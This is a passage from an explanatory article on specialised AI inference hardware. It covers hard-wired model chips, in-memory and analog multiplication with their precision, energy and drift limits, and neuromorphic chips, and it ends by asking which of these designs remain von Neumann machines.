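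The owner of such a chip needs a new chip to run a new model, though a small set of extra weights in rewritable memory could adjust the existing model's behaviour. Taalas says it can turn a model into silicon in two months. OpenAI took about as long to move from GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode in August to GPT-6.1 Sol's in the autumn, so a hard-wired copy of a leading model could be out of date by the time the chip is ready.

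Taalas claims that buyers would still save 60% to 75% of their hardware spending over four years if they replaced the chips three times, which is one set a year. A buyer who wanted each new model within two months would need many more sets, and the saving would shrink or disappear. Hard-wired chips therefore suit jobs where an old model is good enough, such as sorting messages or drafting tokens for a larger model to check.

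mtrajan also doubts that speed alone will win the market. Sun, Silicon Graphics and Cray all sold specialised computers that were faster than ordinary ones, and lost most of their customers once cheap standard hardware became good enough. But this is an argument about sales. A buyer who needs the fastest possible answers from a fixed model could still have good reason to order such a chip.

### Multiplying inside the memory

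Some chips do the multiplication in the memory cells. The Corsair, from the start-up d-Matrix, has digital arithmetic built into its 2 GB of SRAM. mtrajan lists 30,000 tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, at 2 milliseconds per token, which would give 60 users 500 tokens per second each. The model would fill 18 of these processors even at 4 bits per weight.

Analog chips go further and let the laws of electricity do the arithmetic. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. When the chip applies a voltage to the cell, Ohm's law gives the result:

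current = voltage × conductance

The cells form a grid. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows, and the currents from all the cells in a column flow into the same wire, where they add up. With inputs of 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 4, 5 and 6, the cells pass currents of 4, 10 and 18, and the wire carries 32. This is the inner product from Backus's example, but the grid computes it without looping or fetching any weights. A grid of 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications at once. Designers usually represent negative weights by pairing two cells and subtracting one current from the other.

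Precision is the main difficulty. The chip can't set a conductance exactly, and the current fluctuates slightly from one reading to the next, so a cell typically holds only about 3 or 4 bits. The total is also hard to measure at full precision. The product of an 8-bit input and a 4-bit weight takes up to 12 bits, and the sum of 256 such products can take 20. Reading out all 20 bits would be very slow and use a lot of energy, so designers usually settle for around 8 and lose the finer detail.

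The circuits that turn currents back into digital numbers also use much of the chip's area and energy, and each extra bit of precision at least doubles the energy they need. A fast 8-bit converter uses roughly 5 picojoules per reading, or 0.02 picojoules for each of the 256 multiplications in a column. A digital multiplication and addition uses 0.38 picojoules, and fetching a 16-bit weight from HBM uses about 110. Even with their converters, analog chips can therefore use far less energy than chips that fetch weights from HBM, but their advantage over digital chips that keep weights in SRAM is much smaller.

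The stored weights also change with time. In phase-change memory, which many research chips use, the conductance drifts downwards:

conductance at time t = starting conductance × (t / t₀)^(−ν)

Here t₀ is the time of the first measurement after programming, and ν is typically around 0.05. If t₀ is one minute, a cell loses about 30% of its conductance in a day and 48% in a year. The chip can scale up its results to compensate, but cells drift at different rates, so some error remains until the operator programs the weights again.

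Analog hardware has run only small models. In one of the largest demonstrations, in 2023, IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights on five chips with close to its normal accuracy. At 9 million weights per chip, Llama 3.1 8B would need about 890 chips and DeepSeek-V3 about 75,000, although these were research chips and denser ones are possible. In 2025, an IBM-led group retrained language models with up to 3.8 billion weights to tolerate analog errors. The retrained models performed about as well as ordinary models with 4-bit weights, but only in simulation.

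Attention doesn't suit phase-change cells either, because it multiplies by keys and values that are new for every token, and the cells are slow to write and eventually wear out. Most designs therefore leave attention to digital circuits.

Analog arithmetic isn't especially fast either. Another IBM chip from 2023 took about 130 nanoseconds to multiply a vector by a 256 by 256 matrix, and four times as long in a more precise mode. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, each with at least four multiplications in sequence, which would take 32 microseconds per token in the fast mode. That limits the model to about 31,000 tokens per second, or 6,300 times the human baseline, not counting the time to add up partial results, run attention or send data to other chips. In the more precise mode, the limit is about 7,900 tokens per second.

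### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely. Their artificial neurons send each other brief signals, or spikes, and a neuron that receives none stays idle. Intel's Loihi 2 does this with digital circuits and stores the strength of each connection in SRAM beside the neurons that use it. Hala Point, which Intel introduced in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts.

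The language models that run on such chips are much smaller than you might expect from those numbers. In 2025, researchers ran one with 370 million weights on Loihi 2, using a design that avoids ordinary matrix multiplication. In early results, it had up to three times the throughput of ordinary models on a small GPU, with half the energy. A standard language model would benefit less, because most of its intermediate results aren't zero and few of its neurons would be silent.

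The label "brain-inspired" also covers more conventional hardware. IBM's NorthPole has more in common with Groq's chips than with Loihi. It uses digital cores with 224 MB of memory spread among them, and it has no spikes. In 2024, 16 NorthPole cards ran a model with 3 billion weights at less than a millisecond per token.

Patel and Singh judge that neither neuromorphic chips nor photonic chips, which compute with light, are ready to run the largest models in production. Results so far support this view. Neuromorphic chips have shown good energy efficiency on small models, but no serial speed advantage over SRAM chips or wafers.

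### Which designs are still von Neumann machines

Groq's and Cerebras's processors still follow the von Neumann architecture. They fetch instructions and weights from memory, and an operator can load a different model by changing the memory's contents. Their memory is closer to the cores than in conventional hardware, where the cores share one long path to memory. Each core on a Cerebras wafer reads its own 49 KB at about 48 GB/s, so the wafer resembles 900,000 small von Neumann computers working side by side, each limited by the bandwidth of its own short path to memory.

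Loihi 2 is harder to classify. It has no central memory or single sequence of instructions, but its cores still fetch connection strengths from SRAM when a spike arrives. The d-Matrix design is also a mixture, because it multiplies inside the memory but runs programs in the usual way.

Analog grids depart from the von Neumann architecture because each stored weight stays in its cell. The digital circuits around them still follow that architecture, so a complete analog system has to fetch its KV cache.

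The HC1 departs furthest from conventional hardware because its wiring fixes both the weights and the order of the calculation. It is even less flexible than ENIAC, which operators could reprogram by moving cables.
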